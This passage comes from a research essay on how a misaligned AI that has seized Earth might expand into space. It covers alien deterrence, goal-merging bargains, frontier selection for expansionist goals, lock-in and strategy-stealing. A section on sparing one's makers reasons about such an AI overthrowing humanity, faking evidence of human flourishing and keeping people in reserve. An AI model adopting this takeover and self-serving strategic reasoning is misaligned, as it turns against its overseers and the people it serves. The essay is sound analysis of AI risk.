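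Dam does not conclude that holding fire is better, and unseen parties can even make a strike worthwhile. In one example, striking reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A stronger attacker is then slightly less likely to find the agent alive, which is enough to make attacking elsewhere its better choice. Distance also changes the result. With six later steps, the limit rises from 39.8 to 76.8 per cent if no unseen party is close enough to respond before the fifth. Civilizations a billion light years apart would have few witnesses nearby, so fear of witnesses would restrain them less, but they would also have few neighbours to strike.

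Hiding from such strikes would do little to protect the AI in the scenario, because that works against enemies that search for targets from a distance and leave everything else alone. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, expanding civilizations fill the space they reach, so they would arrive at the AI's star whether or not it had hidden. The AI also uses much of the Sun's energy and must release it as heat, which makes it hard to hide. Dam's model likewise assumes that anything able to attack takes up space and is never perfectly cold, so others can in principle detect it.

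It would be late to start hiding now, because Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for about two billion years, and a civilization with a good enough telescope could have detected it. Korhonen argues that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to place automated sentinels around most stars, and that waiting for its victims to develop technology would be a deeply flawed strategy. The survival of life on Earth is therefore some evidence that no such civilization is nearby.

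An AI whose goals needed very little energy could still move what it valued into an unremarkable asteroid and shut down everything else. That might protect it from a distant laser, but not from a civilization that dismantles every asteroid it finds.

### Threats and bargains

Korhonen writes that in 1954 a study group for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to start a war with the Soviet Union before it could build enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. Much as in the dark forest, the reasoning was that if war was bound to come and would only grow more destructive, it was better to fight it early. The United States did not attack, partly because some Soviet warheads would have got through and losing even one city would have been a catastrophe.

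Korhonen thinks the same fear would restrain civilizations in space. An attacker could seldom be sure of destroying every outpost and ship, and the survivors would have strong reason to retaliate. They would not need large forces, because a one-tonne craft moving at half the speed of light has kinetic energy equivalent to about 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, around half the yield of the world's nuclear stockpile. Flights between stars take decades or longer, so a defender would not have to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which removes one of the main dangers of nuclear deterrence on Earth.

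Deterrence depends on the size of the enemy. A one-star AI could threaten every planet of a neighbour with a few systems, but not a civilization with a million galaxies. It could instead make itself less worth invading by threatening to wreck its own system as soon as an invader arrived. But if its goal was to protect a red car there, that threat would be believable only if it expected the invader to destroy the car anyway.

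The case for expansion leaves out an advantage of being small. A civilization with a million galaxies like the Milky Way has about 250 million billion stars, so leaving one alone would hardly affect it. A small AI's threat only has to make taking its star more trouble than it is worth. An AI that had settled a thousand galaxies would have far more that others wanted.

However, a rival might attack out of fear rather than for resources. Korhonen suggests that the most dangerous neighbour may be a civilization that can build interstellar craft but stays in one system, because its vulnerability gives it a strong motive to strike first. An AI that stayed in one system might not plan to attack, but its neighbours would have reason to suspect that it did.

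An agreement could remove the suspicion if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Forethought illustrates how hard checking can be with a deal between Earth and the Andromeda galaxy, in which each side promises to use some of its resources for the other's benefit. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, Earth will keep its own promise for more than two million years before finding out. The guard AIs could enforce the deal locally if both sides trusted them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both.

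That third AI could replace the other two, in which case they would have merged their goals. It might maximize

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ measure how well each side's goals are satisfied, and the weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how strong each was when they made the deal. Suppose U₁ reaches its maximum if the car stays red, which takes one star, and U₂ rises in proportion to the number of stars devoted to the aliens' project, up to 250 million billion. The merged AI will set aside a star for the car as long as w₁ is more than about four billionths of a billionth of w₂. Satiable goals are therefore extremely easy to accommodate.

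A rival that could conquer the AI at no risk would have no reason to give the AI's goals any weight, so even a good bargain depends on the AI having some ability to resist. The bargain also depends on what the rival wants. Jim Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that whether AIs from different civilizations merge their goals or fight will depend heavily on the aliens' values, a subject he says nobody is working on. Aliens that wanted the car painted blue would find the deal much less attractive than aliens that did not care about cars.

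### Sparing one's makers

Some people argue that an AI that expects to negotiate with aliens has a reason to keep humanity alive, because it might want evidence that it is safe to deal with. If it killed its makers, aliens might conclude that it destroys anyone weaker, and treat it as a threat or refuse to trade with it. Some of them might be AIs that share their own makers' values and would punish it. Sparing people would also leave the AI the option of killing them later, whereas it couldn't undo their extinction. Sparing them would take few resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that built collectors around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose almost no energy.

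This argument's main weakness is that the signal may be easy to fake. Visitors would have trouble telling whether people were flourishing or had been drugged into looking happy, and the AI might find it easier to kill everyone and forge the records. If visitors expected forgery, they would ignore the evidence, and the AI would have no reason to produce it. Even genuine preservation would do little to help visitors distinguish cooperative AIs from ruthless ones if it took almost no resources, because a ruthless AI would also spare its makers if that reliably earned trust.

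People could also endanger the AI by building a second AI or siding with the aliens. Aliens able to inspect the AI's mind would not need indirect evidence. Defenders of the argument reply that opening one's mind to a stranger of unknown ability is risky, so evidence visible from outside would still be useful.

The strength of an AI's reason to spare its makers also depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers only the effects its choice causes, it will spare people only if it expects somebody to find out and care. If it reasons that similar AIs elsewhere will make the same choice, it may see sparing its makers as a way to bring about a universe in which AIs can trust one another. Even so, the AI in this scenario has already overthrown its makers, and anyone who talked to the survivors would learn that. At most, the argument supports sparing people as a hedge that takes few resources,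 which could mean keeping only a few alive in a reserve.

An AI could spare people, keep treaties and wait before expanding without changing its goals, and may do it all for the sake of something unrelated, such as a red car. Expecting to be inspected could change its goals, because alien visitors that could read its mind would trust a real commitment to keeping promises more than a calculated one, and the AI might rewrite itself to have that commitment. Even then, it could expand into every unclaimed galaxy without breaking a promise.

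Merging could even spread expansionist goals. If the AI with the red car agreed to merge with aliens that wanted as much territory as possible, the merged AI would protect one star for the car and continue to expand for the aliens' reasons. The original AI never cared about territory, but it would get everything it wanted by agreeing to an expansionist successor.

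## How a settlement frontier can select for expansionist goals

Step 6 of the argument is that expansionist goals could also spread without any bargain with aliens, if an AI's own colonies compete for empty stars and the ones that want territory most get there first. The best case for this is still Hanson's 1998 mathematical model of colonists moving outward from a single origin.

### The race at the frontier

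In Hanson's model, a small ship called a seed lands at an empty star and founds a colony. The colony turns local matter into machines, which make more machines. After some years it uses what it has built to launch seeds of its own, each aimed at another empty star. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many of them on the way. The first seed to land at a star keeps it.

The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the flight is

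G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

Here R(s) is the resources the colony has available after growing for *s* years, C is the resources needed to build and launch one seed, and A(x) is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive a flight of *x* light years. If seeds fly at speed *v*, and we ignore the time they need to stop, a generation lasts T = s + x/v years. The lineage advances *x* light years per generation, so its average speed is x/T.

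If each colony at the front left two surviving seeds, some lineage could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther and still replace itself, so it would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until no lineage had more survivors than it needed to replace itself. In the long run, the lineage at the front is therefore the one with the highest x/T among those with G of at least 1, and its G is exactly 1. Each colony may launch many seeds, but on average only one founds a new colony.

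In this invented example, half the seeds still in flight fail every ten light years, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and a colony that has grown for *s* years can launch (s/10)³ seeds. The table gives the longest flight that still leaves one survivor.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Length of flight (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
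|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 | 18 | 50 | 35.0% |
| 20 | 8 | 30 | 80 | 37.5% |
| 27 | 20 | 43 | 113 | 38.1% |
| 50 | 125 | 70 | 189 | 36.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 299 | 33.3% |

Colonies that launch after 27 years advance fastest. Those that launch sooner have too few seeds to cross a long gap, and those that wait longer don't gain enough distance to make up for the delay. A colony could wait 100 years and aim its thousand seeds at stars only 30 light years away. About 125 would survive, far more than survive from a colony at the front, but the lineage would advance at only 19 per cent of the speed of light, and the stars ahead of it would already be occupied.

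Small differences in speed add up over many generations. Suppose one lineage launches 1 per cent fewer seeds because it builds a monument at every star. Its flights have to be slightly shorter, and its average speed falls by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. After about 2,300 generations, when the leaders have crossed 100,000 light years, the width of the Milky Way, the monument builders are 80 light years behind. That is nearly two flights, so the leaders' descendants already hold the stars the monument builders would have aimed for.

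Hanson concludes that colonists at the front would come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". In 2012, Carl Shulman gave the name "Locusts" to the extreme case, agents that care only about expanding as fast as possible.

The derivation is sound, but it shows only which strategy for growing and launching wins. Agents with many different goals could adopt that strategy, including one that plans to expand first and build monuments later. Selection changes which goals are common only if agents with goals other than expansion pursue them along the way and so fall behind.

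The spread of farming shows how a way of life can take over without anyone preferring it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi distinguishes this kind of change from one in which competition alters what people value. Step 6 needs competition to alter values, because defensive expansion would already produce colonists who behave like Locusts without sharing their goals.

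### Who ends up with the territory

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about life a million years from now, describes the resulting society. Colonists at the front live without luxuries, take large risks with individual seeds, and develop each star system as fast as they can, without regard for its long-term future. Those who fall behind become more reckless, since only a lucky gamble could bring them back to the front.

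The chapter also treats the colonists who stay behind differently. In 1998 Hanson expected stragglers to keep their ancestors' preferences and chase the frontier, leaving large quiet regions where the resources for fast growth were gone but vast resources for slower growth remained unused. In 2008 he pointed out that a lineage could leave a few settlers at each star, long after the main launch, and lose almost nothing in the race, so selection against doing so would be weak. He also assumes that even a moderately developed colony can repel invaders, so these settlers would hold the region indefinitely.

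The composition of the front therefore does not determine who holds the territory behind it. Suppose 90 per cent of the colonies at the front belong to a lineage that abandons every star after launching, and 10 per cent to one that always leaves settlers. The second lineage will hold the stars it settled and can spread into those the first abandoned, so it may end up with nearly the whole region. Selection for speed and selection for holding territory can favour different agents. Hanson thinks the settlers' way of life would be somewhat arbitrary, because it would depend on details of their ancestors' character that selection at the front had never acted on.

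This means that a lineage with modest goals, such as a red car at every tenth star, need not lose the race because of those goals. But a lineage whose colonists refuse to launch seeds, or launch them slowly to avoid disturbing anything, would still have very little territory.

Hanson offers the chapter as a simple baseline for comparing other futures. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. That estimate is for a humanity that might or might not coordinate, so the chance should be lower for the descendants of one AI that already completely controls its home planet.

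### Selection within and between civilizations

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalizes Hanson's idea by separating two selection processes. Within a civilization, agents whose values favor survival, copying and expansion gradually gain resources at the expense of others. Between civilizations, those with the most expansion-prone values gain more territory. Buhler expects the first process to matter far more, unless a civilization's values become fixed before selection has time to change them.

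Selection between civilizations is weak because it happens in few rounds. A civilization normally arises once, expands and then meets its neighbours. Selection among colonies can go on for many rounds, because a colony founds other colonies, which inherit its goals and compete in their turn. Suppose 10 per cent of civilizations have expansionist goals and each ends up with twice as much territory as each of the others. After that single round, the expansionists hold about 18 per cent of the territory. If the same doubling happened ten times in a row, as it could among colonies, they would hold more than 99 per cent.

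The effect may be smaller than even a doubling. One commenter on Buhler's post thought its strength would depend on how fast ships can travel. If very efficient engines let everyone approach the speed of light, a mildly expansionist civilization would spread almost as fast as a fanatical one.

A single round of selection is weak only among civilizations that all expand. If one AI stays at its star while a rival takes a million galaxies, the difference in territory is large enough to make the rival's goals dominant without a second round.

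In a footnote, Assadi reports researcher Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem of uncontrolled competition will arise again every time civilizations from two planets meet. Assadi names three things that could limit such competition: a world government, strong agreements among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. An AI that rules Earth amounts to a world government, but it wouldn't govern the aliens it meets, so only an agreement or a strong defence could stop competition from starting again.

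The number of possible rounds depends on distance. If neighbouring civilizations start about a billion light years apart, a typical territory might be a billion light years across. A conqueror expanding at nearly the speed of light could cross about sixteen such territories before reaching the edge of the reachable universe, 16.5 billion light years away. Wars or negotiations that slowed it down would lower that number. Sixteen rounds would be enough to make a consistently successful kind of civilization much more common, but that is far fewer than the thousands of generations in Hanson's race.

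These later rounds would also reward different abilities. Before contact, colonies compete to reach empty stars. Once two civilizations share a border, the advantage goes to whichever is better at fighting or bargaining. A well-prepared AI with satiable goals might then do as well as one that valued territory for its own sake. If defenders have a large enough advantage, the border doesn't move and neither side's goals spread.

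Selection also acts before a civilization starts settling space. In a comment on Buhler's post, Will Aldred lists natural selection, cultural evolution and the danger of self-destruction as earlier filters on a civilization's values. Within a species, contests among countries, companies and individuals decide who shapes the first machines that can settle space. Another commenter wrote that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem more ambitious than average, but not drastically.

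Aldred points out that a misaligned AI may lack much of what this history selected for. If its goals came from accidents of training, they could be closer to a random draw from all possible goals than to the values that evolution favoured in its makers. The AI in the scenario might have no inherited desire for territory. But it is not a random draw from all AIs, because it seized a planet, and a desire for control may be one reason it tried.

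### Whether one AI's territory would meet the conditions

Before contact, most selection would have to happen among the AI's own colonies. Hanson's result then requires that the colonies differ in their goals, that they be free to act on those goals, that nobody own an empty system until a seed lands there, and that the race last for many generations. A founder could prevent selection by making any one of these conditions fail.

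A founder that copies itself carefully is unlikely to produce copies with different goals by accident. Copying DNA introduces errors, which is why living things mutate, but a computer can calculate a short code called a checksum from a file and discard any copy whose checksum doesn't match. A 256-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Putting one copy at each of 250 billion stars in each of four billion galaxies takes about 10²¹ copies, so the chance that even one damaged copy gets through is around one in 10⁵⁶. Assadi likewise expects that AI systems could use error correction to preserve complicated values indefinitely, and adds that if a system did drift, people could reset it to an earlier state.

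This removes only one source of variation. A colony that spends a million years solving unfamiliar problems has to learn, and a checksum on the original file does not show whether learning has changed the colony's goals. The colony may also design successors that are better at its work, and it could misjudge their goals.

Exact copying also preserves any differences that exist at the start. Suppose the AI that took over Earth consisted of many cooperating copies, some of which had picked up slightly different long-term goals from their tasks. If each copy launches its own exact descendants, they will all inherit its goals. Hanson writes that one or two initial colonists determined to win the race could be enough, given enough generations. Accurate copying prevents selection only if the founder has settled on a single set of goals before the first launch.

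Buhler's discussion suggests that the next condition, freedom to act, would often fail in this scenario. When a commenter argued that selection needs many diverse agents competing over a long period, Buhler agreed that selection would be weak if an AI's values stopped evolving once it was deployed. Buhler had in mind a different future, in which AIs remain correctable and roughly serve their creators. Some creators want to expand whatever the risk and others want to expand safely, and the cautious ones fall behind or lose influence over joint projects. An AI that has overthrown its creators no longer takes part in that contest, though it could still have internal factions.

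Lock-in means fixing an agent's or a society's goals so that they persist indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets out how AI systems could achieve it, and MacAskill summarizes the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. A dominant government would write a constitution, which could be very complex, and train an AI to understand and enforce it. The government would give that AI control of the police and the military, and store copies of it in several places. From time to time it would reload the original to check that versions that had kept learning still interpreted the constitution the same way. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

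An AI that already rules the planet faces fewer obstacles to lock-in than a human government. It does not age, and it doesn't have to persuade a population that disagrees. It could also reach lock-in gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. An AI could similarly make each generation of colonies a little more reliable than the last, provided it began before any unreliable colony got out of reach.

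According to Hanson's 2008 chapter, while the home system is still growing quickly, it can overtake and defeat colonists who break away, because later ships will be richer and more advanced. Once growth and invention slow down, that threat weakens with distance. If colonists with a wide enough range of goals are already moving outward by then, no central power can bring them back under control. Hanson also describes the opposite case, in which every colonist has nearly the same character and works to prevent wider variation in its neighbours, descendants and future selves. That shared character would then determine how colonization went, even if the colonists preferred to go slowly.

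So lock-in can work over cosmic distances only if each colony enforces it locally. Guard AIs like those Forethought proposes for human settlers would do this, but with the same danger that one design flaw would appear in every colony. The AI might also hesitate to lock in its goals early if it is unsure that it has understood what it wants. A perfect lock would preserve its mistakes, while leaving room to correct them would also allow some drift.

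Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, because it is hard to police ships moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That is reasonable for competing strangers, but a single founder can give every probe a list of the systems it may settle, and then no colony gains by launching early or travelling light. MacAskill contrasts "finders keepers", the only rule that rewards the fastest settler, with auctions and other ways of allocating star systems. The founder's list works only if colonies obey it, so whether this condition holds depends largely on whether the founder has kept control of their goals.

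The number of generations depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed will be able to travel a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage, and that frequent stops are the fastest way to cover long distances. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan contradicts both assumptions. Sending 40 probes in the hope that one reaches a galaxy four billion light years away amounts to losing half of them about every 750 million light years, compared with every ten in the example above.

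If that is feasible, the AI could settle almost everything in one or two hops. It would send probes directly to every star in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy in reach, and each probe that reached another galaxy would send probes to all the stars there. By the estimates given earlier, the AI would have enough energy for the launches. A star in a distant galaxy would then be two generations from the founder instead of thousands. In the earlier example, where expansionists doubled their territory in each round, two rounds would raise their share from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. Even that increase assumes that the founder starts with a mixture of goals.

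Hanson's own results support this. He finds that if the risk per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much to colonists at the front as a million that can travel twice as far, or a thousand that can travel four times as far. The race therefore strongly favors tougher seeds. In the example above, doubling the distance over which half the seeds fail raises the front's speed from 38 to 43 per cent of the speed of light. It also doubles the length of each flight, which halves the number of generations in which selection can act.

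The long race could return if there is much more coarse dust between the galaxies than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, or if the founder's probes are too slow. Suppose they travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and a colony on their route spends 40 years building up and then launches probes at 99 per cent. The colony's probes would overtake the founder's after about 170 light years. If the founder had launched at 99 per cent and the colony at 99.9, the overtaking would happen after about 4,400 light years, still a short distance compared with the gap between galaxies. Direct launches leave little room for selection only if the founder's probes already travel at about the highest speed anyone will ever reach.

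Selection also works only if the same strategy keeps winning for long enough. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change has kept selection weak in modern times, because institutions that suit one level of technology may not suit the next. Hanson avoids this problem by assuming that his colonists reached the limits of technology long ago. An AI that waited until its ships were nearly perfect would fit Hanson's assumption, but it would also have had the most time to settle its goals and design its colonies to keep them.

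### What expected contact adds

In 1998, Hanson mentioned the possibility of a frontier meeting another civilization as a risk that would affect large regions at once, but he left it out of his model. Expecting contact can still indirectly affect the colonization race he modeled, by changing how many colonies the founder creates and how it treats them.

The largest effect of expecting alien contact may be that an AI founds colonies at all. An AI with satiable goals and no fear of aliens might stay at one star, where there would be no frontier for selection to act on, but expanding for defence would create one. How long colonies then competed for territory would depend on the kind of defence the AI wanted. A thousand outposts with sensors, or a buffer within the Milky Way, would involve few generations of colonies and little competition for land. Denying galaxies to rivals would require spreading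 much more widely, with more chances for a colony to break away.

Fear of rivals could also make the AI hurry. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a sole ruling AI might feel pressed by alien competition to build more powerful successors before it could verify that they shared its goals. If those successors founded the first colonies, the colonies might start out with different goals, and error-free copying would then preserve the differences. But an AI that expects to meet aliens in a billion years has little reason to hurry, since it could spend a million years testing a successor and lose very little territory.

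Expecting contact also gives the founder a reason to let colonies think for themselves. An outpost that must face an unknown enemy hundreds of millions of years later will need to learn, design weapons and make decisions its founder did not foresee. The more freedom it has, the more its goals may change. But divided colonies make a weaker defence, and a rebel colony could attack long before any alien does, so a cautious AI might instead control its colonies more tightly. Nobody has modelled which response would be more common.

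Expecting contact with aliens may lead an AI lineage to prepare, but contact cannot eliminate unprepared lineages until it happens. A lineage that ignores the aliens keeps all its stars until they arrive, probably hundreds of millions of years from now in the model of Hanson and colleagues. Until then, it can lose ground only to other colonies descended from the same founder.

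## Whether agents with other goals can keep pace

A race for empty stars rewards colonists who launch early and travel fast. Hanson and colleagues write that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to this kind of selection. An agent that foresaw the competition could therefore expand as hard as its rivals and pursue its own goals after the race.

### Expanding first

Carl Shulman introduced the Locusts in a 2012 thought experiment about two advanced civilizations that begin colonizing from nearby stars at about the same time, with the rest of the reachable universe empty. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could travel at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start using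 the resources they had claimed.

The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do after the race, which the Locusts' probes would not need. But any self-copying probe already has to carry mission software, star charts and a huge technical library, perhaps many billions of gigabytes of data. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this. Data storage is also a small part of a probe's mass compared with its engine, shielding and machinery, so the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more.

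The reachable universe extends only 16.5 billion light years, so the race would end long before a penalty of one part in a trillion mattered much. If the race went on forever, the Locusts would eventually get far enough ahead to enclose the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. Shulman estimated that if the two began 10 light years apart, the penalty would be negligible after 10 billion light years of travel but overwhelming after a trillion trillion.

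Shulman also expected the racers to become less wasteful over time. Early on, a little extra speed could win many future colonies, so both sides might burn whole star systems for fuel. They might also use the systems behind the front to build telescopes or lasers that help those at the front. As the universe filled up, there would be fewer colonies left to win, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

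Hanson agreed that patient racers could end up with much of the territory, but thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He seems right, provided that billions of years of learning do not change the probes' goals before they are due to stop.

The figure of one part in a trillion covers only the weight of the instructions. It assumes that the Eudaimonians are willing to do anything the race requires and want as much territory as possible. An AI that wants one red car would join the race only if it thought the car's safety depended on joining.

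### Why fear of rivals weakens selection

Buhler's "convergent preemptive colonization argument" extends Shulman's point to other goals. If agents of every kind colonize first, selection has little to work on.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the civilizations in some region have expansionist goals and 90 per cent have satiable ones, and that every civilization that expands ends up with an equal share of the territory. If none of the satiable civilizations expects rivals, they all stay at home and the expansionists take practically everything. If one in ten satiable civilizations expects rivals and expands at full speed, the expansionists get about 53 per cent. If half of them do, the expansionists get 18 per cent, and if all of them do, the expansionists get 10 per cent, which matches their share of the civilizations. As more agents expect rivals, their goals have less effect on how they expand,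 and expansionist goals bring less of an advantage.

The calculation counts only civilizations that expand at full speed. An AI that settles its own galaxy for safety and then stops affects the shares almost as little as one that never leaves its star. Many satiable AIs might settle only their own galaxy even if they were sure that rivals existed, since it may provide most of the security that size can offer.

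How much a civilization gains from being slightly faster depends on where it and its rivals start. If two civilizations expand toward each other from opposite ends of an empty region, and one is 1 per cent slower, their border shifts by only a quarter of 1 per cent of the distance between their homes. If the slower one has neighbours on every side that expand at the faster speed, it ends up with about 1.5 per cent less volume than if it had matched them. If it is 10 per cent slower, it loses about 15 per cent. These figures assume that borders stay where the two sides meet.

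When two fleets leave the same star, the faster one reaches every distant system first. An AI whose goals slow it down slightly therefore has much more to fear from a breakaway faction of its own colonists than from aliens a billion light years away.

### Strategies that some agents cannot copy

Paul Christiano named the more general claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In his example, a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does, so humans as a whole would keep 99 per cent.

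The argument works only if each group can copy whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano calls influence flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. The Eudaimonians apply this idea to space by collecting galaxies now and deciding how to use them later.

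Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Several arise because an agent cares about something besides its final share. If the AI spent everything it had on influencing the future and the humans spent only a tenth of what they had, the AI's share could rise from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Agents that do not mind if the world ends can take risks that others cannot. A 1 per cent minority might also threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the other 99 per cent could not credibly make the same threat.

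Christiano also lists human fragility. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people could not threaten anything that matters as much to it. An AI with satiable goals might be similarly vulnerable to aliens. If it values one particular car, a rival can threaten that car, but the AI may have nothing comparable to threaten, since a rival that wants a million galaxies would lose little if one were destroyed.

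In a comment on Christiano's post in 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI built to respect its users' immediate wishes would also be limited by their mistakes, including their failure to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that has overthrown its users does not have this limitation. Christiano replied that an AI should follow what its users would want after reflection.

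Dai returned to the subject in April 2026 with a two-player game, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. At most one player can win. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster, in which both lose, at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if B also passes, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

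We can solve the game by working backwards. If B gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5, so B will press. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders and B wins without taking any risk. A cannot copy B's strategy, because A cares about avoiding disaster and B does not.

An AI that wants to protect a red car could be in A's position. If it met aliens that would leave the car alone, it might prefer to give up every other star rather than risk a war that could destroy the car. It would get nearly everything it wanted, and the aliens would get the territory. Agents with goals like the AI's would then control less and less of the universe, even though nobody had been harmed.

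Some replies defended the assumption. One argued that if people had completely solved AI alignment, the contest would be mostly constant-sum for those who care chiefly about long-run resources, meaning one side's gain would be the other's loss, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Another said that people who invoke the assumption usually want to know why it fails in a given case, and by how much. Dai answered that the possibility of a destructive war is enough to keep the contest from being constant-sum. Even if the parties negotiate easily and nobody destroys anything, those who can credibly threaten to do so will get better terms.

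Dai also pointed out that the entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so two agents that each held half of a region's matter could do less computation in total than one agent that held all of it. That would increase competition among agents that want as much computation as possible, but it would matter little to an AI with modest needs.

### Locusts and scruples

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished wasteful races from contests with Locusts. If a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, races a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, each might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Both would end up with less to build with, so they have an obvious reason to negotiate a halt. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn a galaxy for a 1 per cent gain in speed. Carlsmith compared bargaining with them to cooperating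 with a program that always cheats.

A Eudaimonian that burns as much as the Locusts do wins territory but has little left to fill with happy people, while one that burns less may lose the territory. An AI that needs only one star can compete more easily because it has no use for the rest of what it owns. If it became convinced that its safety depended on winning, it could burn every galaxy but its own and give up no more of what it values than a Locust would.

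Carlsmith's remedy is to stop anyone from creating Locusts, or to stop Locusts from becoming powerful. This frightens him, because it could require extensive control over what people may create or become. The wrong people might gain that control, or it might keep the world from changing. Even an AI that ruled Earth could not apply this remedy to alien Locusts, and their advantage would depend on how much burning resources helps them compete.

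Carlsmith listed other disadvantages. Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while others save resources because they do not care whether their successors share their values. Some agents do not consider whether a strategy is terrible by their own standards.

Buhler compares two groups that both want to create happiness, one of which also wants to avoid causing suffering. He measures the handicap of the group that wants to avoid suffering by how much suffering it would cause, per unit of happiness, if it expanded without restraint. The other group has no such handicap and can begin expanding at once.

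Buhler argues that the scrupulous group cannot postpone all of its worries about suffering until after it expands, as the usual reply suggests. Expansion might require computer programs that suffer, and a war with other civilizations could cause vast suffering, so the group would want to prepare for both before it set out. Its values might also drift or be corrupted by an enemy, and it would have more to lose from this than its rival. He adds that its members may feel worse about suffering they cause than about suffering they fail to prevent, which would make them hesitate to expand at all. They could try joining the less scrupulous group to make it more careful, but he expects that group to get rid of anyone who slows it down.

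These are plausible reasons for hesitation, but Buhler does not estimate how long it would last. One commenter suggested that the agents most concerned about suffering might not need to win a race, because they could set off vacuum decay, which nobody could stop.

An AI with satiable goals might have other aversions, such as a dislike of disturbing planets. How much an aversion matters depends on what keeping pace requires. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagined that a civilization could reach the limits of technology only by covering half its planets with computer chips. Those who hated the idea would refuse, and more advanced civilizations would eventually defeat them. The commenter compared technological maturity to the summit of a mountain. If many paths lead up, an agent that refuses one can take another, but if there is only one, only goals compatible with its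 steps survive.

Caution and reflection before acting take time, but whether this matters depends on how often an agent has to stop for them. In the earlier example of Hanson's race, the fastest colonies launched after 27 years and a generation took 113 years. If one lineage spent another 11 years before each launch checking its successors' goals, it would advance about 9 per cent more slowly and soon fall out of the race. If probes instead flew directly to other galaxies, the lineage would need to check only once or twice in a journey of millions of years.

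A single long delay at the start can even be an advantage while technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the travel speed by one billionth of the speed of light. He suggests that competing groups might therefore wait to launch until their technology matured, though a weaker group would have a reason to leave early and in secret. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried instead that a hurried race to launch would disadvantage people who want to reflect and leave no time to put safeguards in place everywhere.

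In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson compared the benefits of faster probes and of a shorter delay in using the matter they reach. Faster probes help more if a civilization starts early in the universe's history, while a shorter delay helps more if it starts late, when other civilizations have begun to crowd it. Delay therefore hurts latecomers most, and a civilization that sees no others may not know whether it is a latecomer.

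### How much a race would waste

Agents that want to use their resources can easily keep pace with Locusts if racing takes few of those resources, but if it takes most of them, keeping pace leaves little to use. Hanson's title, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, suggests that racing takes most of them. Dai defended that view in the 2026 thread, arguing that colonizing space is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to dividing a fixed prize, because each racer can burn more to take a larger share.

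Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed. He thought a very small fraction of a civilization's resources would be enough to send an absurd number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would not help, though he said he had not looked into the matter closely. Dai posted an answer written by a language model. According to that answer, the energy needed grows without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light, so competitors would have to turn almost all their matter into propulsion. Another participant replied that the answer lacked numbers, and that going faster than a certain speed brings no meaningful gain.

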